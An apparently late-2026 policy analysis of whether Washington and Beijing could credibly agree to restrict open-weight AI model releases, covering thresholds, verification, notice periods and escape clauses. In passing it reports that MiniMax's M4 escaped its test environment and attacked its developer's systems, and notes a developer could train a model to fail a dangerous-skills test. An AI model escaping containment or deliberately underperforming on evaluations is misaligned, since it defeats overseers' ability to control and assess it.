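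The governments acted quickly when they already had a rule and only had to pause or extend it. China took nearly 11 years to turn a missile pledge into a regulation because it had to build a control system as well as agree to one. A release promise made in early December 2026 would have fallen between these extremes, since China had a draft catalogue to amend and the United States had export-control powers but no rule that covered published weights.

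Beijing's political system did not consistently make it act faster. In the truce, the two governments acted three days apart. Beijing did move faster on fentanyl than a democracy might have, but it used a power to schedule drugs that American officials also have. The United States had placed fentanyl-type drugs under a temporary class control in February 2018, before China did.

Both governments often cite limited ability to comply, but it explains fewer of their failures than one might expect. It was a serious obstacle only with precursor chemicals, where officials had to control thousands of small companies and substances with ordinary uses. Few laboratories can train a model with trillions of parameters, and they need large data centres, so enforcing a release limit would be more like controlling missile manufacturers than chemical traders. That would make compliance easier for both Beijing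 and Washington, although the courts could still restrict what Washington can do.

The failures of will had different sources. Beijing's came mostly from the same leaders who had made the promise, or from agencies under them, when their interests changed or another dispute intervened. Washington's clearest failure, the withdrawal from the Iran deal, came from a new president who had publicly opposed the deal from the beginning. Foreign governments could see that withdrawal coming for two years, but they had no similar warning of the M-11 shipments or the security ministry's hacking. A broken promise still does harm when it is expected, but the other side can prepare, for instance by not giving up much in the meantime.

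### Disputes about something else

Both governments have tied their promises to other issues, which can help or hurt those promises. China openly reduced its cooperation on a security problem after an American action over Taiwan in 2022, and it did the same in 1992 if the missile shipments were connected to the F-16 sale. Trump left the Iran deal partly over missiles and armed groups that it did not cover, and he used tariffs to obtain action on fentanyl.

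With the model's invented numbers, a 0.95 chance that the agreement survives each period made future cooperation worth 11.8, enough to outweigh a temptation of 10. If there is also a one in ten chance each period that a quarrel over Taiwan ends the agreement, the chance of survival drops to 0.855 and the value of cooperation to about 6.7. The government then breaks its promise unless it expects a further penalty of at least 3.3. Linkage might supply that penalty. If the other side would respond to a release by cutting off minerals or chips, causing a loss of 4, the government would keep its promise.

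Threats over minerals seem effective. They helped bring Washington to Busan in 2025, but the events of November 2026 suggest that leaders who value the wider relationship may not carry out such threats.

A temporary suspension is the worst kind of linkage for model weights. When Beijing stopped cooperating on narcotics in August 2022, it left its law against fentanyl in place, so the two sides lost time but could resume police work 15 months later. A limit on releases could not be resumed that way, because developers could publish their withheld models during the gap. The most encouraging part of China's record is therefore that its class control on fentanyl survived both the Huawei crisis and the Pelosi visit.

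### What five cases cannot show

A different selection of promises could favour either side. A Chinese official would probably start the list with the August 1982 joint communiqué, in which Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. An American might add the January 2020 trade agreement. By the economist Chad Bown's count, China bought less than 60 per cent of the American exports it had promised to buy under that agreement. Promises that both governments kept without complaint are hard to find because people rarely write about them.

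China alone made three of the five promises and the United States alone made one, so comparing the two countries' success rates would be meaningless. The evidence is also lopsided, because most of what outsiders know about Chinese compliance comes from American intelligence agencies, prosecutors and companies, which do not investigate American compliance as regularly.

The cases also involve very few leaders. Trump ended the Iran deal and approved the chip rule, and Xi made China's promises on hacking, fentanyl and export controls. It is impossible to tell from this record how much of the conduct was due to the two political systems and how much to the two men. A president who valued the Iran deal could have renewed its waivers under the same Constitution, and China shipped missiles to Pakistan under leaders who shared power far more than Xi does.

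## Agreement terms that rely less on trust

Washington and Beijing have both broken promises by choice, and neither has institutions that would reliably stop it from doing so again. They could still write an agreement that requires less trust. The threshold they choose affects whether anyone can detect a breach, and other terms can make a breach less tempting or give the other side time to prepare. Negotiators developed most of these terms for tariffs and weapons, so they may not suit model releases, which nobody can undo. A company in Paris or Tokyo could also publish a model without breaking any promise between the United States and China.

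### What each threshold catches

Limits on compute, size and ranking would cover different models. In October 2026 ChinaTalk reported, using estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, that no released Chinese model had been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. The closest had used about a fifth of that. But four had at least two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

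By early December there were at least six. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", meaning roughly three trillion parameters. The company had put the model's weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On 3 December the Shanghai company MiniMax unveiled M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews.

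M4 is far above the size limit but probably well below the compute limit. It contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token (a fragment of a word), so only 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion parameters are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. If MiniMax used 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, M4 took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of the limit. It would need about 250 trillion tokens to reach the limit of 10^26. A model that used all 2.74 trillion parameters for every token would reach it with about six trillion tokens.

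American open models are smaller. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active (Shivam, 2026, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*). On a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 operations in training, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B used about half as many. Grok-3, which xAI kept closed at launch, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish Grok-3's weights in about six months, but it is unclear whether the company did.

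| Threshold | Open models above it | How a developer could avoid it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | No Chinese model known, possibly Grok-3 | Train more efficiently, or learn from a stronger model's answers | An estimate, often wrong by a factor of two |
| Two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8, but no American model known | Build a smaller model, or reuse its layers | The exact number, once the file is public |
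| Top ten in the world | Four on one index in September 2026 | Wait for rivals to overtake it, or score badly | The score, if both sides accept the test |

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, so they already have good reason to use it sparingly. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. A compute limit would therefore apply to American developers earlier than to Chinese developers with similar models.

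Parameter count is a poor measure of a model's ability. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, notes that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came within one point of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a widely used index, although DeepSeek's model has about 60 times as many parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 runs the same layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters. A fixed limit of two trillion could therefore eventually cover many ordinary models and miss smaller, more dangerous ones.

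A ranking comes closer to measuring ability, but a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming any safer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four strongest models on one index were closed and the next four were open, so a rule covering the top ten would have applied to at least four open models.

A fixed test of dangerous skills would avoid that problem. Willison quotes an Anthropic study that asked models to take full control of a program by exploiting its flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Two governments could forbid the release of any model that passed a similar test. But a developer could train a model to fail it, and users could then restore the ability with more training. Scores can also change quickly even when no one is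 cheating. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French company Mistral raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores with three weeks of extra training.

Negotiators could combine the two approaches by requiring tests for every model above a low parameter count and using the results to decide which ones a company may publish. Outsiders could then see whether a published model should have been tested, even if they disagreed about the result.

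### A limit that stops nobody

Beijing could promise to enforce a limit of 10^26 operations without holding back any known model. A limit of two trillion parameters would restrain Moonshot and MiniMax, but no American open model on record is that large. Under either limit, one government would have no known models to withhold, so its compliance would reveal little about whether it can be trusted.

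Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington sees a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is willing to enforce the limit. A willing government would block a restricted release 90 per cent of the time, and an unwilling one would block it 30 per cent of the time for other reasons. If Washington sees Beijing block a release, it should raise its estimate of Beijing's willingness to 75 per cent. But as long as no Chinese company has a model above the limit, Beijing has nothing to block whether it is willing or not, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

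Weiss's work on protests suggests that Beijing could make its promise more believable by publicly stopping a popular release, such as that of M4's weights. MiniMax has told users to expect the weights, and its shares rose by as much as 48 per cent the day after the launch. But if MiniMax delayed the release without a public order from the state, Washington couldn't tell whether the state had intervened or the company's own reviewers had found a problem. The reviewers might have good reason to hesitate, since M4 escaped from its test environment during development and attacked MiniMax's own systems.

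Washington would need a lower limit to send a similar signal. A limit of one trillion parameters would have covered Ergo, but Amazon has already published it.

### What outsiders can and can't see

Anyone can see that a model has been published, but it is much harder to establish how much compute was used to train it. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was more than four times the true figure. A model with an estimated 8 × 10^25 operations could easily be on either side of the limit.

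Outsiders can learn little more from hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* reports that Moonshot's disclosures about Kimi K3 point to Nvidia chips made for export and to a second supplier that the company did not name. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said Chinese companies could easily rent processors abroad, according to The Decoder. Washington's November rule may make such rentals harder, but it also gives companies another reason to hide where they train their models.

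Outsiders also can't see whether a government approved a release. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, China required exporters of powerful models to register with its commerce ministry. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights to foreigners as an example of what companies must register. Washington doesn't know whether Moonshot registered or whether any official considered stopping the release. Without that kind of information, it couldn't tell whether a breach of an agreement was voluntary or involuntary.

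An agreement could require each government to send the other a list of its decisions on models above the threshold before companies release those models. If a company released a model that its government had listed as refused, the other side could demand that the government punish the company. If the model was listed as approved, the government could not blame the company. The listed refusals would be less useful, because a government could claim to have blocked a model that didn't exist or that the company had never meant to release.

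### The inspection dilemma

Inspectors could settle some of these questions, but they might learn too much. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though doing so would save both of them money, because inspections that show whether a government is complying can also reveal that government's weaknesses to its rival. If one government needs inspectors to see more than the other can safely allow, they will not reach a deal, even if both want the limit and intend to keep it.

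One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors had to examine secret sites to find banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons to hide.

A compute limit for AI would create the same difficulty. To confirm that a Chinese company had stayed below 10^26 operations, inspectors would need to know which chips it used, where and for how long. If some of the chips were in a Malaysian data centre, the US Commerce Department would know where to cut off supply. American developers would worry that inspectors might learn their training methods or help someone steal their weights. Publishing a model reveals its design anyway, so inspection would be most intrusive for the models that companies had agreed to withhold.

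Researchers are looking for ways to check compliance that expose less sensitive information. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. With the right hardware, a government might confirm that a developer had followed a rule without seeing its data or weights. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. The paper is also about the large-scale development and use of AI, which is harder to monitor than a public release.

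If an agreement sets a size or capability threshold for releases, a published file above it is itself evidence of a breach, so inspectors don't need to enter a data centre. Coe and Vaynman's problem returns if a government wants to check a model before publication, while the release can still be stopped. Chinese companies often offer models through an API first, which partly solves this. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, less than two weeks before it published the weights, and Willison reports that Z.ai waited only three days with GLM-5.2. If an agreement required 60 days of hosted access before any release, foreign evaluators could test the model through the API as customers do. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested Kimi K3, according to Ding and Anderson.

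The hosted version may have filters that hide what the weights can do, and the developer could publish a different version from the one tested. American companies would also have to give access to Chinese testers, whom OpenAI and Anthropic normally exclude. The test results could be sensitive too. Paul Triolo told VOA that whether the planned channel for AI incidents lasts would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information, and a testing arrangement would face the same problem.

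### Parallel rules at home

The two governments could each pass a domestic rule with the same threshold instead of signing a treaty. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps about a week later. Neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its part, but they had no inspection records to settle the matter.

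Parallel rules on AI weights would work best if they used the same definitions, required both governments to publish their decisions and took effect on the same day. Each government could then see which companies the other's rule bound. Beijing would have to remove the automatic licences for open releases from its draft. Washington would need a statute that could survive a First Amendment challenge, and until Congress passed one, Beijing would have reason to keep its own rule suspended.

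Such rules make each government's commitment easier to see and help restrain companies that might ignore an informal promise, but either government could still repeal its rule and let developers publish within hours. The rules also don't bind a French company and may not bind a Chinese team that moves to Singapore. Negotiators could close part of that gap by covering any developer that a Chinese or American company controls, wherever it trains its models.

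### Advance notice

Since 1988 an agreement has required the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. An agreement on AI weights could require longer notice, perhaps 90 days, before any release near the threshold. During that time, the other government could object or test the model, and hospitals and banks could fix the flaws it might exploit. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai voluntarily did something similar when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

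A notice period reduces the loss from a broken promise, so the other side needs less confidence to rely on it. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, the loss from a permanent release was 20 and the required confidence was 80 per cent. If defenders could use the notice period to prevent half the damage, the loss would fall to 10 and the required confidence to about 67 per cent.

They would need enough time to install the repairs as well as write them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Notice would also do little to protect against a model that could help design a pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in 90 days. A developer that expected an objection might also publish early.

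A company in a third country would not have to give notice under this agreement. Defenders would still have some warning, because new abilities usually appear in closed models first. In October, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. That gap helps only if closed-model companies share what they find with the people who need to prepare.

### Short terms and what happens when they end

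Governments often limit how long an agreement lasts when they can't predict how it will affect them. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos analysed a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and linked both limited terms and escape clauses to this uncertainty. An AI agreement would clearly face it too. Since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI (2026), so a threshold based on today's closed models could cover ordinary open models by next summer.

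Renewal lets the two sides change the threshold without accusing each other of a breach, and respond if a third-country company publishes a stronger model. But short terms can make the promise less credible. If each side expects only an 80 per cent chance of renewal each year, the agreement has the same survival rate as in the earlier model, in which the government needed a domestic penalty of about 4.9 to keep its word. With a two-month term, like the latest extension of the trade truce, the agreement would face that risk six times a year.

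When a term ended, developers could also publish everything they had held back, as they could during a lapse in the rule. Negotiators could prevent this with a clause that restricted any model completed during the agreement for, say, two more years. Each government would have to put the clause in its domestic licences, because a government that had let the agreement lapse might not honour the clause voluntarily. The threshold could then change every six months while the restrictions on individual models lasted much longer.

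### Escape clauses

"The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions" (Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) argues that an agreement may last longer if governments can sometimes suspend their obligations under it. A government can't predict when an industry's demand for protection will be too strong to refuse. If the agreement allows a temporary exception with a penalty, such as compensating trading partners, the government can accept the penalty and later return to the rules. The penalty must be large enough to stop the government from treating every inconvenience as an emergency.

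That reasoning depends on the exception being temporary, but a release of weights is permanent. In the earlier example, the releasing side gained 10 and the injured side lost 20, so fair compensation would be twice the gain. No payment would make up for help with a biological weapon.

An escape clause for AI would have to permit something short of publishing the weights. A government under pressure from a developer could let the company sell hosted access more widely or give the weights to selected institutions under contract. MiniMax plans to restrict a special cyber edition of M4 to security researchers who meet its requirements, according to Mediasat. The weights could still leak, but far fewer people would have a copy, and the developer would know who they were.

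The most drastic way to escape an agreement's limits is to withdraw from it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI agreement would have to require a full new notice period after any suspension and forbid weight releases until that period ended.

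### Penalties that return by default

Under reciprocal suspension, one side stops keeping its promise when the other breaks its own. This may deter a government that wants to protect its companies' market share, because rival companies could then release their weights too. It works badly against dangerous models. If Beijing allowed the release of a model that helped terrorists, Washington would do little to make Americans safer by allowing the release of another.

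The penalty should therefore affect something else that governments can restore later, such as tariffs or access to chips. The record of November 2026 suggests that leaders may avoid such penalties when they want a summit to go well. The export-control truce offers a way around this reluctance, because the American rule on subsidiaries returns when the pause expires unless officials extend it. An agreement on weights could likewise set a tariff cut to end every three months unless each government confirmed that the other had complied. A government that saw a breach would only have to withhold its confirmation. In the repeated-cooperation model, this makes a response to a breach more likely.

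Either side could abuse the arrangement by withholding confirmation because of an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan or soybean trade. An independent technical panel could limit this abuse by reporting whether a release had exceeded the agreed limit, though the two governments would still have to agree on its members. The panel would also need to decide who was responsible for a model from a third country, so that Washington did not punish Beijing for a French release.

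### Releases from third countries

Developers outside the United States and China already publish capable models. Mistral put the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its training data and code, according to Mozilla. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) lists several Japanese developers, including Preferred Networks and Sakana AI. Mistral's model would not yet undercut a limit of two trillion parameters, but it would undercut a limit of one trillion, the kind Washington would need if it wanted to show restraint.

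If a developer outside the United States and China released a stronger model, the bargain would weaken even if both governments had kept their promises. American and Chinese companies would lose users to that model while their own stayed private, and attackers would still get a powerful model. The agreement could let each side publish models no more capable than the best one already published anywhere. This would spare both countries a restriction that no longer protected anyone, but a company could exploit it by helping a partner in a third country train and publish a powerful model, then claiming the right to match it. The exception should therefore not count models whose developers received weights, staff or substantial computing power from a company in either country.

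Washington could influence foreign developers through export controls. Khawam argues that these can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Training a very large model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the Commerce Department already requires licences to ship them to some countries. It could add a condition to those licences that restricts the release of model weights. Beijing has less influence over hardware outside China, but it could ask for the same restraint from governments that want Chinese technology or help with their own models.

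Neither leader has shown much interest in using that influence to restrict releases abroad. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, and it would be hard for him to promote that while asking them to withhold their best models.
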